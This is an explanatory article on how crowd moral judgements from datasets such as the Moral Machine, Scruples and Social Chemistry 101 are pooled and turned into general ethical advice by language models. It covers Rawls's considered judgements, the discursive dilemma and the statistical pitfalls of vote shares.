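# Turning Individual Moral Judgements into General Ethical Advice with Language Models

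## From particular answers to general advice

Turning individual moral judgements into general ethical advice starts with cases, each a description of one particular situation. People judge whether somebody acted acceptably, who was at fault in a quarrel, or which of four replies to a delicate question is best. A language model then uses many such judgements to produce an advisory statement, a general sentence that tells people or an AI system how to act in a whole class of cases, such as "Do not break a promise for your own convenience." A person may act on this advice after asking a chatbot whether to cancel on a friend, or a company may use it to grade what its chatbot writes.

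General statements are useful because they are short, people can read and dispute them, and they apply to situations that no survey included. The scope of an advisory statement is the class of cases it is meant to cover. Overgeneralisation means giving a statement a wider scope, or more force, than the judgements behind it support. For example, a few hundred answers about broken dinner dates can end up being used to support a statement about promises in general.

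Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models, which they note increasingly serve as moral advisors. Most of the evaluations they found check whether a model matches human judgements on carefully curated scenarios. A model could pass such a check and still give poor general advice, because agreement on those scenarios doesn't establish how far its advice should extend beyond them.

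A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on billions or trillions of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. During this training, as Brophy (2025) explains in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, the model absorbs grammar and facts along with the values and biases in the text. So it already has habits of moral phrasing before anyone shows it a survey answer. Researchers can then steer it by prompting, which means writing an instruction for it to continue from. A prompt might contain the votes on eight cases and a request for a rule that fits them. Researchers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as thousands of cases paired with people's verdicts. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's internal numbers and so affects what it writes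 afterwards.

### A promised dinner

The following example, including its votes, is invented to illustrate the parts. You promised to meet a friend for dinner and did not go. One hundred people say whether that was acceptable. In every case except G, you gave the friend no notice.

| Case | Why you did not go | "Acceptable", out of 100 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A | A better invitation came | 8 |
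| B | You preferred to stay in | 30 |
| C | Your parent was taken to hospital | 97 |
| D | A stranger needed first aid | 95 |
| E | Your boss ordered overtime | 55 |
| F | The friend often cancels | 48 |
| G | You wanted rest, but told the friend a day ahead | 70 |
| H | You forgot | 15 |

The last column lists vote shares, the fraction of respondents who gave a certain answer to a case. Almost everyone excuses the hospital and the first aid, and almost nobody excuses the better invitation, but respondents are nearly evenly split on overtime and the unreliable friend. If the hundred people are a random sample, the standard error of a vote share p is the square root of p(1 − p)/100, or about 5 percentage points for both of these cases. The usual 95 percent interval runs from roughly 45 to 65 percent for E and from 38 to 58 percent for F. A hundred answers are too few to show whether most people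 in the wider population would accept either excuse.

### Report, forecast and advice

Case B can lead to a report, a forecast or advice. The report is that thirty of the hundred people found it acceptable to skip the dinner and stay in, which anyone with the answer sheets can check. The forecast is that about 30 percent of similar people would also accept it if you skipped a friend's concert for the same reason. It may be wrong, because a concert differs from a dinner or because the hundred respondents were an unusual group, but another survey would show the error. The advice is "Do not stay in when you have promised to meet a friend", and another survey would not be enough to show whether it is wrong.

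If researchers asked a thousand more people about case B and the share stayed at 30 percent, the standard error would fall from 4.6 points to 1.4, and the forecast would improve. The extra answers would not help settle whether you ought to have gone to the dinner, unless you already accept that most people's disapproval is a reason against doing something. Philosophers call this the is–ought problem: no conclusion about what someone ought to do follows from premises that only describe how things are.

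Several premises could close the gap between what most people judge and what an adviser should say. One is that ordinary people judge everyday promises reliably, so a large majority is good evidence of what is right. Another is that standing up a friend is wrong largely because it disappoints an expectation, in which case the votes come close to measuring what matters. A third is that an adviser to the public should defer to the public's view even when that view is mistaken. Each of these is a moral claim that needs defending, and they have different implications for case E, where opinion on overtime split 55 to 45. If majorities matter because people judge reliably, that split is weak evidence and the adviser should perhaps say nothing about overtime. If the adviser should defer to the public, the adviser should side with the 55. If expectations are what count, the opinion of a hundred strangers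 is a poor substitute for what this particular friend expected. The argument from expectations is plausible for dinners, but much less so where the person harmed has no part in the shared understanding.

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) asks what we can conclude about how a machine should act when 70 percent of annotators believe an action is right and 30 percent believe it is wrong. It cites a 2018 survey on self-driving cars in which most respondents preferred that the car run over overweight people rather than athletes. A model could predict that preference perfectly, but few people would want it built into the car's software.

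The step from reporting people's judgements to giving advice is easy to miss because the same sentence can do both. "It is wrong to stay in" can summarise the votes, predict the next respondent's answer or advise someone to go out. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (2023), a survey of moral concepts in language-technology research, lists nine papers from 2006 to 2022 that propose "ethical advisor" models. Their designers trained them mainly on descriptions of what people judge, then expected them to make normative judgements (about what ought to be done).

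Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argued against this in a critique of Delphi, a model that returns moral verdicts on short descriptions. Such a model estimates p(j | s), the probability that a person gives judgement j about situation s. Even if the estimate is excellent, the output resembles what one would get by polling the population that supplied the training data, and the training gives no reason to expect more. Yet they hold that a verdict on a new situation is already a prescription. They add that someone describing a population's morals expects conflicting judgements and records them, whereas someone who wants a single standard of conduct has to deal with the conflict.

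In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Delphi's developers, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), present the judgements they collected as those of particular participants and do not necessarily endorse them as correct. This describes the data fairly, but a user who types in a situation reads back "it's wrong", with no mention of participants. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists this blurring of description and prescription among the criticisms of the project.

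People's judgements are still relevant to advice. Knight points out in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, which leaves little choice but to justify them by some appeal to human judgement. The remaining questions are which judgements to use and how to use them.

### Rawls: from judgements to principles

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the philosopher John Rawls (1951) asked whether a reasonable method exists for testing moral rules and the decisions people base on them. His method begins by choosing competent judges. A competent judge needs only normal intelligence, but must know the facts of the case, look for reasons on both sides, be willing to reconsider, and be able to imagine everyone's interests as if they were the judge's own. Rawls refused to define competence by a person's verdicts or principles.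 He wanted to use the agreement of competent judges as evidence for a principle, which would be circular if they counted as competent because they accepted it.

He then narrowed the judgements themselves. A "considered" judgement, in his sense, meets seven conditions:

- the judge faces no foreseeable consequences for giving it;
- the judge stands to gain nothing personally from it;
- the case involves an actual conflict of interests, preferably of an ordinary kind, and is not hypothetical;
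- the judge has inquired into the facts and all concerned have had a chance to speak;
- the judge feels certain of it;
- competent judges give the same judgement on similar cases at other times and places;
- the judge did not reach it by deliberately applying ethical principles, since a judgement that came from a principle cannot honestly test that principle.

The dinner survey would do badly by Rawls's standards, because its cases are hypothetical, the friend never gets to speak, and nobody asked the respondents how sure they were. The demand for stability matters most for anyone who works with vote shares. Where competent judges divide, Rawls saw no ground for confidence in any of their judgements. By that standard, a 55 to 45 split gives no support to "acceptable", and the overtime case drops out of the evidence. Jiang and colleagues describe their work as a scaled-up version of Rawls's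 proposal, with crowdworkers supplying the judgements. The work is large in scale, but crowdworkers' responses to short written situations are far from considered judgements as Rawls defined them.

The next step is to find what Rawls called an explication, a set of principles that a competent person could apply to the same cases to reach the same verdicts. The principles need not describe what caused the judgements or what people meant by their words. One can refute an explication only by finding a considered judgement that it contradicts or does not cover. The principles should also be simple, because a separate principle for every case would gain nothing. In the dinner example, the principle "Break a promise to a friend only when somebody urgently needs you" agrees with the majority on the better invitation, the evening in, the hospital, the first aid and the lapse of memory. It fails on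 case G, where 70 people accepted a wish for rest as a reason to break the promise, given a day's notice. Either the principle needs a clause about notice, or 70 percent is too little agreement to count against it.

Rawls called explication an empirical inquiry and a heuristic device for finding principles worth considering, and he did not think a good fit justified those principles. He wrote that if reasonable principles exist, there is a presumption that a successful explication will come close to them, because the judges and their judgements have been carefully selected. This is the reliability premise again, with its conditions stated. He then set four tests for the principles: they should reproduce the considered judgements, win the acceptance of competent judges after free discussion, resolve existing disputes and new hard cases to the satisfaction of nearly everyone, and sometimes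 prevail against a considered judgement. His example of the last was people who blame someone for a trait that person could not have changed even by choosing to. When shown the rule against such blame, they often withdraw the judgement and keep the rule. A researcher could begin to run only the first test on a table of votes.

That fourth test grew into reflective equilibrium, the idea for which Rawls is better known. He introduced the term in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, insists that the term names this state and not a method, though many philosophers also use it for the process. He also finds two accounts in the book, one in which the equilibrium helps to justify principles of justice and one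 in which it helps to describe a person's sense of justice. This suggests that Rawls himself found it hard to keep description and justification separate.

In Case F, someone who first excused you because the friend often cancels may be convinced by the principle that another person's unreliability does not release you from your word, and change the verdict. Someone else may think it over, remain just as sure of the verdict, and add an exception to the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a narrow and a wide version of this process. The narrow version fits principles to initial judgements with only minor corrections. In the wide version, a person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other areas, and may give up any of the initial judgements.

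The hundred survey respondents do none of this. They never see the principle that somebody later draws from their answers. Some philosophers do use surveys in this process. In one proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher takes case judgements, but not principles, from the public, on the grounds that philosophers' own judgements are seldom independent of their theories. The drawback, according to the entry, is that the judgements and principles are no longer adjusted to each other, because they belong to different people.

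An older objection comes from the philosopher Richard Brandt, who argued in 1979 that people's confidence in their starting judgements is no reason to think those judgements credible, so the finished system may be a coherent fiction. A person firmly convinced that morality requires killing at random could build principles around that conviction. Defenders reply that wide reflection challenges most such views, though they admit that a few may survive it. This reply has some force for a person who actually does the reflecting, but it does not defend a rule that merely fits a set of votes.

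Turning votes into advice takes several stages. Researchers choose and describe cases, collect judgements and pool them. A model then writes rules from the pooled answers, or learns to give verdicts without stating any rule. A person or a program applies the result to new situations and settles any conflicts between rules. Finally, someone tests the result on cases held back from the earlier stages and on people who receive the advice.

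## Collecting and pooling people's answers

In the dinner survey, a hundred people judged eight cases as "acceptable" or not. Real collections contain far more answers, and they differ in what respondents saw, who the respondents were and which replies they could give. These differences limit what anyone can conclude from the answers, however many there are.

### Forced choices between two crashes

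The Moral Machine is a website, opened in June 2016, where visitors choose what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and somebody is bound to die. Each dilemma consists of two pictures. In one, the car stays on course and kills one group of characters, and in the other it swerves and kills another group. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

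A program assembles the groups from twenty characters, including a baby, a homeless person, a male doctor and a cat. A session has thirteen dilemmas, with two each on species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status, and one that is entirely random. The program also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone sees the same dilemma twice.

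Respondents have to click on one of the two pictures, even if they think the answer depends on how the pedestrians came to be there or that the car should ignore people's ages. The click doesn't record their reason or how hard they found the choice. The scenarios also lack the uncertainty of real driving, because the car identifies every character correctly and every death is certain. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable.

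The visitors were volunteers. About 70 percent were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census figures for age, sex, income and education, and only the preference for sparing pedestrians changed much. This correction assumes that people who visit the site answer as people of the same age, sex, income and education who would never visit it would. Awad and colleagues call this a strong assumption.

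### Verdicts on real quarrels

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) draws its cases from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did or might do and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users reply with one of five short verdict codes, usually with some comments. The collection has 32,766 anecdotes, posted between November 2018 and April 2019, and 626,714 judgements. In a subset of 2,500 anecdotes, 54.4 percent of the judgements blamed the other party, 29.8 percent the poster, 4.8 percent everyone and 8.9 percent nobody. The remaining 2.1 percent asked for more information, which is the closest available verdict to "it depends".

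In one anecdote, a salesperson knocks, and the author says "Sorry, not interested" and shuts the door before the visitor can speak. A friend thinks this was rude. Seven commenters used the forum's code for "you are not at fault", which the collection records as seven votes for "other is wrong", meaning the salesperson. Some of the seven may have meant only that the author did nothing wrong. The forum has a separate code for cases where nobody is at fault, but people typing a quick reply may ignore the distinction. Many commenters also explain their reasoning, but the program that extracted the verdicts kept only the tally.

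The median anecdote has only eight votes. If 60 percent of the forum's users would excuse an author, and the verdict is treated as a simple yes or no, eight randomly chosen users would produce a majority against the author about 17 percent of the time and a tie about 23 percent.

The cases are also slanted, because one party to the quarrel tells the story and the other never gets to reply. Aijaz, Batra and colleagues, who collected 13,576 cases from similar forums, warn in *Moral Compass* that some posts may be exaggerated or entirely made up. An invented quarrel can still test a moral judgement, as the dinner example does, but such posts are not a reliable sample of what people actually quarrel about. The voters are Reddit users, whom Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues describe in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* as primarily young men in North America.

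The second part of Scruples contains 10,000 short dilemmas. Lourie and colleagues shortened the anecdotes' titles to bare actions, paired these at random and asked five paid online workers which action in each pair was less ethical. All five thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Workers who found both actions acceptable could not say so. The answers therefore only rank the actions against each other, and a rule such as "Do not ask people to quiet their children in a library" would go far beyond what the five workers said.

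Lourie and colleagues screened workers before they could contribute, scoring their reliability by how well they agreed with one another. This makes sense if the question has a right answer that careful workers will find, but on a moral question it may also remove people who think carefully and disagree. Rawls refused to define competent judges by their verdicts for a similar reason.

The same moral pattern may appear in several collections only because they contain the same people's votes, so finding it repeatedly does not necessarily confirm it. Clausen and colleagues examined 45 collections for testing the moral judgement of language models and traced the vast majority back to three: Scruples and two others that also rely mainly on Reddit and crowdworkers. One of the derived collections is the Commonsense Norm Bank, on which Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi.

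### Majorities and vote shares

Pooling turns many people's answers into one result. The crudest way to pool the dinner survey is to average everything. The respondents gave 418 "acceptable" answers out of 800, or 52 percent. You can't use this figure to decide whether to go to the dinner, because it mixes the hospital case with the better-invitation case. It also depends on which cases the researchers included. Adding three more emergencies, each with 96 votes for "acceptable", would raise the average to 64 percent even though nobody had become more lenient.

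Pooling within each case avoids that problem. A majority verdict labels a case "acceptable" if more than half of the respondents chose that answer. In the dinner survey, it labels the hospital, the first aid, the overtime and the day's notice "acceptable" and the rest "wrong". Overtime, with 55 votes, counts the same as the hospital, with 97, and the unreliable friend, with 48, counts the same as the better invitation, with 8. Anyone looking for a rule that fits these labels has to explain why overtime excuses you and a friend's unreliability does not, even though the two differ by only seven votes and a new sample could easily reverse their labels.

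Keeping the vote share avoids this distortion, but a share based on a handful of votes can be a poor estimate of what people in general think. All five workers condemned the request in the library, but 100 percent of people may not. A common remedy is to assume how likely each share is before anyone votes, then adjust for the votes. If every share between 0 and 100 percent is assumed equally likely, the estimate after k votes out of n is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For five out of five this gives 6/7, or about 86 percent. Lourie and colleagues used a more general version that allows several possible verdicts, and fitted the starting assumption to the whole collection.

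Lourie and colleagues estimated how well any predictor could identify the verdict with the most votes. Their hypothetical best predictor is given the true vote shares in the community but not which users happened to comment. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it would score about 0.71 on the anecdotes and 0.85 on the short dilemmas. It would fall short of 1 because the recorded winner is partly luck when opinion is divided and few people vote. In most of their comparisons, language models trained on the full spread of votes predicted that spread better than models trained only on majority verdicts.

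A vote share does not show how sure people are. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured certainty in 54,827 verdicts on 135 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. They reduced the verdicts to "author at fault" and "author not at fault", and had a language model rate how certain each comment sounded. In one example, 48 percent of commenters find the author at fault and 88 percent of those are certain, while 52 percent find the author not at fault and 65 percent of those are certain. A majority vote clears the author, but if only the certain votes count, as Rawls's conditions would require, the author is found at fault by 42 percent of all commenters to 34.

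Chen and colleagues also tested how seeing such figures affects people. They asked 2,159 participants to give a verdict on each of two dilemmas and say how confident they were. Some participants then saw how the forum had split, some saw how certain each side was, and some saw both. A control group saw neither and chose a topic label for the dilemma. Everyone then answered again.

| What participants saw | Judgements that weakened |
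|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% |
| How the forum had split | 15.9% |
| Both | 12.1% |

A judgement "weakened" if the participant switched verdict or became less confident. Among those who saw only the split, 27.3 percent of judgements weakened when the participant was in the minority, and 7.9 percent when the participant was in the majority. The figures also made some people more confident, even though nobody had given them an argument. Among judgements where confidence could still rise, it rose without a change of verdict in 8.6 percent of cases in the control group and 25.9 percent among those who saw the split. When participants saw both kinds of information, their judgements still weakened less if their own side was more certain, but the other side's certainty had no clear association with weakening.

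This is a problem for anyone who treats forum votes as separate pieces of evidence, because commenters can read earlier verdicts before they write their own. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to the original post, partly to make the votes more independent, but people who reply directly may still have read the other replies. A hundred comments may therefore carry less information than a hundred answers given in private. The experiment measured immediate reactions to a summary, and Chen and colleagues deliberately chose mostly divided cases, with a minority of at least 30 percent in 105 of the 135, so it does not show how large this effect is on the forum. They also stress that their results do not show whether the revised judgements were better.

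### Giving each feature a weight

Each vote share describes a single case, but advice also has to cover cases that nobody has voted on. One way to extend the votes to new cases is to break each case into features and estimate how much each feature changes the vote share. In the dinner survey, the "acceptable" vote averaged 96 percent in the two cases where somebody urgently needed you and 38 percent in the other six. The weight of urgent need is the difference, 58 percentage points.

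The weight of giving notice is harder to estimate because only case G includes it. Case G's 70 percent is about 20 points above the average of the other seven cases and 40 points above case B, where you also preferred a quiet evening but gave no notice. Using case B therefore doubles the estimated weight, although the votes are the same. The comparison with case B is fairer because the cases are more alike, though "wanting rest" may sound better than "preferring to stay in". But adding 40 points to the hospital case would predict that 137 percent of people accept it, so notice cannot have the same weight in every case.

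The Moral Machine's random design deals with much of this. Because the program varies the features independently, young and old characters appear equally often in the path of the car, as passengers, and so on. Awad and colleagues could therefore compare averages directly. For age, the weight is

P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old),

averaged over the other features. Statisticians call this the average marginal component effect. For age it came to 0.49, one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer. In each of these dilemmas a younger group faces an older one and exactly one group survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1. A difference of 0.49 therefore means that visitors spared the younger group about 74.5 percent of the time. For staying on course the weight was only 0.06, a split of 53 to 47.

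The first figure could arise even if most people think age should not matter at all, so the weight does not establish that three quarters of people want cars to favour the young. Suppose that 49 percent of visitors always save the younger group, and the other 51 percent ignore age and follow some unrelated rule, such as always letting the car go straight on. The second group will save the younger characters half of the time by chance, which adds 25.5 points to the 49 and gives 74.5 percent again. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the apparent preference for treating lives unequally came from the forced choice between two groups of victims. This is strong evidence against turning the weights into advice about whom a car should spare.

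The weights also depend on the mix of dilemmas. Those about age always set younger characters against older ones, and those about gender always set women against men. Awad and colleagues point out that if they had included equally many dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, the weights for age, gender, fitness, status and species would have roughly halved. Age cannot help anyone choose between two elderly groups, for example. The weight for age would then have been about 0.25 instead of 0.49, with no change in visitors' views. Whether age appears to matter more than lawfulness can therefore depend on how often the designers made the groups differ in each.

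Somebody also has to decide how much each respondent counts, because the votes themselves cannot settle this. Awad and colleagues pooled all visitors equally, which gives the most influence to the countries that sent the most visitors. They also discuss giving every country the same influence, which would put Luxembourg level with China, and weighting countries by population, which would favour the largest. They consider each option justifiable but open to criticism. The choice affects the worldwide result because countries differ. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a cluster that includes much of Latin America.

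In some moral formulas, the weights do not come from votes. Aijaz and colleagues score actions by a weighted sum of their consequences, the person's intentions and the principles involved, and users can adjust the weights to favour one ethical theory over another. The moral priorities in such a formula come from whoever sets the weights, so the large collection of cases behind it does not mean that the public chose those priorities.

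### When pooled verdicts contradict pooled reasons

So far the respondents have given only verdicts. Asking for their reasons as well might improve the advice, but pooling reasons creates a new difficulty. Suppose you told your friend "I'll be there on Friday unless work goes mad", and then your boss ordered overtime. Ana, Ben and Carla all accept that you deserve blame if and only if you made a promise and had no adequate excuse for breaking it. They apply this rule as follows.

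| | Did you make a promise? | Did you lack an adequate excuse? | Do you deserve blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Ben thinks that overtime excuses you. Carla thinks that overtime would be a poor excuse, but that your words were too hedged to count as a promise. All three people reason correctly. Yet a majority holds each of these views: that you made a promise, that you had no adequate excuse, and that you do not deserve blame. Together, these views contradict the rule that all three people accept.

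The example follows one that List and Pettit (2002) took from legal scholarship in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. Three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a valid contract. If they vote on the conclusion directly, the defendant is not liable, but if they vote on each condition and the court derives the conclusion from those votes, the defendant is liable. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma. The conflict is starker in another of their examples, where three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, but all three workers vote against the sacrifice because each rejects one of the conditions.

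A cleverer voting rule would not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no pooling method can meet all of the following demands at once:

- it works for every combination of individual opinions, provided each person's own opinions are complete and logically coherent;
- it gives nobody's opinions special weight;
- it treats all questions alike, so that two questions with the same pattern of individual answers get the same collective answer;
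- its results are always complete and logically coherent.

To avoid contradictory answers, a group has to give something up. It can appoint one person to settle contradictions, or leave some questions undecided. It can also give priority to some questions, for instance by voting only on the conditions and deriving the verdict from the results. Discussion may also bring opinions closer together. Majority voting produces no contradictions if an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is at one end and everyone who says no is at the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, so the group's answers are coherent because that person's are. Ana, Ben and Carla cannot line up this way in any order.

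The dilemma can matter in large surveys too. If 60 of 100 people say that you made a promise and 60 say that you had no adequate excuse, the number who accept both claims, and so blame you, can be anything from 20 to 60. If the two opinions are unrelated, it will be about 36, which is a minority. A report that gives only the two majorities would suggest that most people blame you.

If a language model has to write a rule from only the bottom row of the table, it has apparent evidence against the rule that all three people hold, since both conditions are met and there is no blame. It might add an exception for overtime, which Ana and Carla reject, or drop the rule altogether. The individual rows would prevent this mistake, which is a good reason to keep each person's reasons and verdict together. Contradictions of this kind can show up in surveys that ask for reasons as well as verdicts, but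 not in the Moral Machine or Scruples tallies, which contain nothing like the first two columns.

### Whether pooled opinion is a guide to ethics

Even a flawless pooling method would face the objection that averaging people's opinions does not show what is right. Adding respondents does not correct a prejudice that most of them share. If almost everyone in the sample gives little thought to the interests of animals, no votes will stand out as biased, and the average will have the same bias. Respondents to the Moral Machine strongly preferred saving humans over pets, which may be justified, but the strength of the preference is not evidence that it is.

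Researchers also have no agreed independent test of whether the majority was right about overtime, whereas they can check a diagnosis from a scan against later tests. They can remove votes that they consider prejudiced, and sometimes they should. But this requires a moral standard that did not come from the votes, so the result no longer rests on the crowd's judgement alone.

Those who collect such data can reply that it may inform a decision without determining it. Awad and colleagues compare their results with the rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, one of which prohibits distinctions by personal features such as age. They argue that policymakers who give children no special status should be ready to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrifices a child, but they do not conclude that the commission was wrong. A regulator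 can use the survey in this way to forecast public reaction without sharing the public's opinion. Lourie and colleagues are similarly cautious about Scruples, and warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another.

The reply is sound but easy to forget in practice. Later in the same paper, Awad and colleagues welcome the chance to decide as a community what is right and to "make sure that machines, unlike humans, unerringly follow these moral preferences", which would let the preferences decide how machines act. That might be defensible if the public had deliberated and then voted on rules for cars, but visitors to the Moral Machine had only clicked on the outcome they preferred in about thirteen imaginary crashes.

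## Writing a rule of thumb for each situation

Vote shares and feature weights are numbers that someone has to put into words before anyone can use them as advice. A more direct method is to show a person one situation and ask for the general rule it brings to mind. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method on a large scale. Crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb for 104,000 situations, and language models then learned to write more. A rule of thumb is a short sentence that judges a type of action, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am."

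Each situation is a single sentence. About 30,000 are titles of posts on the Reddit forum behind Scruples, 32,000 are titles from a confessions forum, 12,000 are headlines from the advice column Dear Abby, and 30,000 are sentences from short everyday stories. Workers wrote each rule from that sentence alone, without the Scruples forum's votes, so a rule records a norm that one worker thought of rather than a summary of anyone's verdicts.

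### How the instructions set the scope

Forbes and colleagues define a rule of thumb as a description of a cultural norm. But they told workers to explain good and bad behaviour as if to a five-year-old, and many of the rules begin with "You should" and read as advice. Workers wrote one to five rules per situation, each containing a judgement and an action. For example, if a wife tells her husband not to buy his dream boat, "It's mean to squash someone's dreams" meets this requirement, but "Boats are expensive" does not.

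A rule also had to make sense without its situation. In one sample situation, someone is angry at a sister who skipped their father's funeral because of his criminal history. A rule that mentions "the father" and "the narrator" fails because a new reader would not know who they are. The approved rule allows families to cut off contact with anyone who "commits serious crimes". To make the rule self-contained, its writer changed missing a funeral to cutting off all contact, and a criminal history to serious crimes, though the situation doesn't establish that the sister had cut off all contact or that the father's crimes were serious.

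Finally, workers had to avoid being too specific or too vague. For the situation "Not tipping my cashier last Tuesday", the instructions list "Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude" as too specific and "It's rude to be cheap" as too vague. The approved example is "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores". It covers a whole class of shops, but it also reverses the judgement, since the behaviour is rude under both rejected rules. Two workers can give opposite advice about the same cashier if one starts from stinginess and the other from the customs of grocery stores.

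Forbes and colleagues say that this requirement can be the hardest to assess because it is subjective, and their own examples are hard to reconcile. They reject a rule against being cheap, but elsewhere they present a rule against being selfish as suitably general, although it is at least as vague. Their example there of an overly specific rule is that it is rude not to share your macaroni cheese with your younger brother. A worker could write many rules more general than that but more specific than the one against selfishness, such as rules about sharing food or treating siblings fairly, and the instructions do not specify which to choose.

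### Twelve labels for each rule

Workers then broke each rule down along twelve dimensions. They wrote out the action that the rule judges, and recorded whom the rule addresses, who in the situation might take the action, and whether that person actually does so. Further labels record:

- whether the rule concerns morality, social norms, advice or just how things are;
- which broad moral concerns it touches, such as harm, fairness or loyalty;
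- whether people control the action or merely experience it;
- how good or bad the action is according to the rule;
- whether the action is legal, and how much cultural pressure people feel about it;
- how many people probably agree with the rule, and with its judgement of the action.

Expected agreement is a worker's guess at the share of people who would agree with a rule, chosen from options that run from under 1 percent to over 90 percent. The collection has 365,000 breakdowns for 292,000 rules, so most rules have only one. For a subset of 400 rules, Forbes and colleagues collected labels from 50 workers each, which makes it possible to check how far such guesses agree. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) does this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the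 100 workers who labelled this subset, alpha was −0.032. Alpha can be low even when most answers fall into the same few options, but the result is still a strong reason not to treat one worker's guess as a survey.

### A model that writes rules

Forbes and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on the collection, including GPT-2 XL and T5. Given a situation s, the model learns p(r | s), the probability of a rule r. It builds this up one token at a time:

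p(r | s) = p(r₁ | s) × p(r₂ | s, r₁) × p(r₃ | s, r₁, r₂) × …

Training makes the model more likely to produce the rules that workers wrote for each situation. A rule that the model is likely to produce is therefore one that these workers would typically write, whether or not a wider public would accept it.

The training text also includes the labels, so a user can ask for a certain kind of rule, such as one that nearly everybody accepts. Without consulting anyone new, the model then draws from p(r | s, b), where b is the requested label. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to p(r | s) × p(b | s, r). Suppose you stayed in instead of meeting your friend for dinner, and the model can write only two rules. In this example, with invented numbers, "It's rude to cancel on a friend" has probability 0.7, and "It's okay to need a quiet evening" has probability 0.3. Workers would label the rule about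 cancelling "over 90 percent agree" 60 percent of the time, and the rule about quiet evenings 20 percent of the time. The products are 0.42 and 0.06, so asking for a widely accepted rule raises the probability of the rule about cancelling from 70 to 87.5 percent.

The researchers held out a tenth of the situations as a test set. People scored how relevant each generated rule was to its situation, from 1 to 3, and whether it fitted its labels, from 0 to 1. The models sometimes generated the labels themselves and sometimes had to follow labels that workers had given for that situation.

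| Source of the rule | Relevance, model chooses labels | Relevance, labels given | Fit with the given agreement label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rule from the collection | 1.25 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Rule from the most similar known situation | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 XL without its earlier general training | 1.37 | 1.35 | 0.23 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.53 | 2.65 | 0.38 |
| T5 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 0.40 |

T5's rules were nearly always relevant. GPT-2 XL did little better than random selection when trained only on the collection, so its success depended heavily on its earlier training on general text. When asked for a rule with a given level of expected agreement, neither model matched that level more often than a rule picked at random. Other labels worked better. For example, when asked for a certain category of rule, such as morality or advice, GPT-2 XL scored 0.71, compared with 0.59 for a random rule.

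A rule can score high on relevance and still have the wrong scope. "You should never cancel on a friend" is equally relevant whether you cancelled to spend the evening at home or to take your parent to hospital. The raters did not test the rules on other situations, where the word "never" would matter.

### Four rules about one punch

A single situation often involves several norms. Forbes and colleagues give the example "Punching a friend who stole from me", which has four rules.

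| Rule | Whose conduct it judges |
|---|---|
| It is unacceptable to injure a person. | The narrator's |
| People should not steal from others. | The friend's |
| It is bad to betray a friend. | The friend's |
| It is OK to want to take revenge. | The narrator's |

A person can accept all four rules without contradiction and still not know whether the punch was wrong. The rule about injury counts against it. The rules about theft and betrayal explain the narrator's anger but don't establish that it is acceptable to hit a thief. The rule about revenge excuses the wish but leaves open whether the narrator may act on it. To reach a verdict, the person must also judge how much the theft mitigates the injury, which the four rules don't specify.

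The rule about betrayal also needs its label to show whom it applies to. Forbes and colleagues apply it to the friend, because stealing from a friend is a kind of betrayal. Without the label, a reader could just as easily apply it to the narrator, who punched a friend.

Lee and Goldwasser (2022), in *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media*, found that many situations from the Reddit forum had few rules, and that in most of these the rules supported only one side. They added opposing rules by reversing the judgement and keeping the action. For someone who asked a stranger at the gym to stop talking to them, "It is okay to not want to randomly make new friends" would become "It is not okay to not want to randomly make new friends". This gives both sides a rule, but no worker wrote the new one and few people would defend it.

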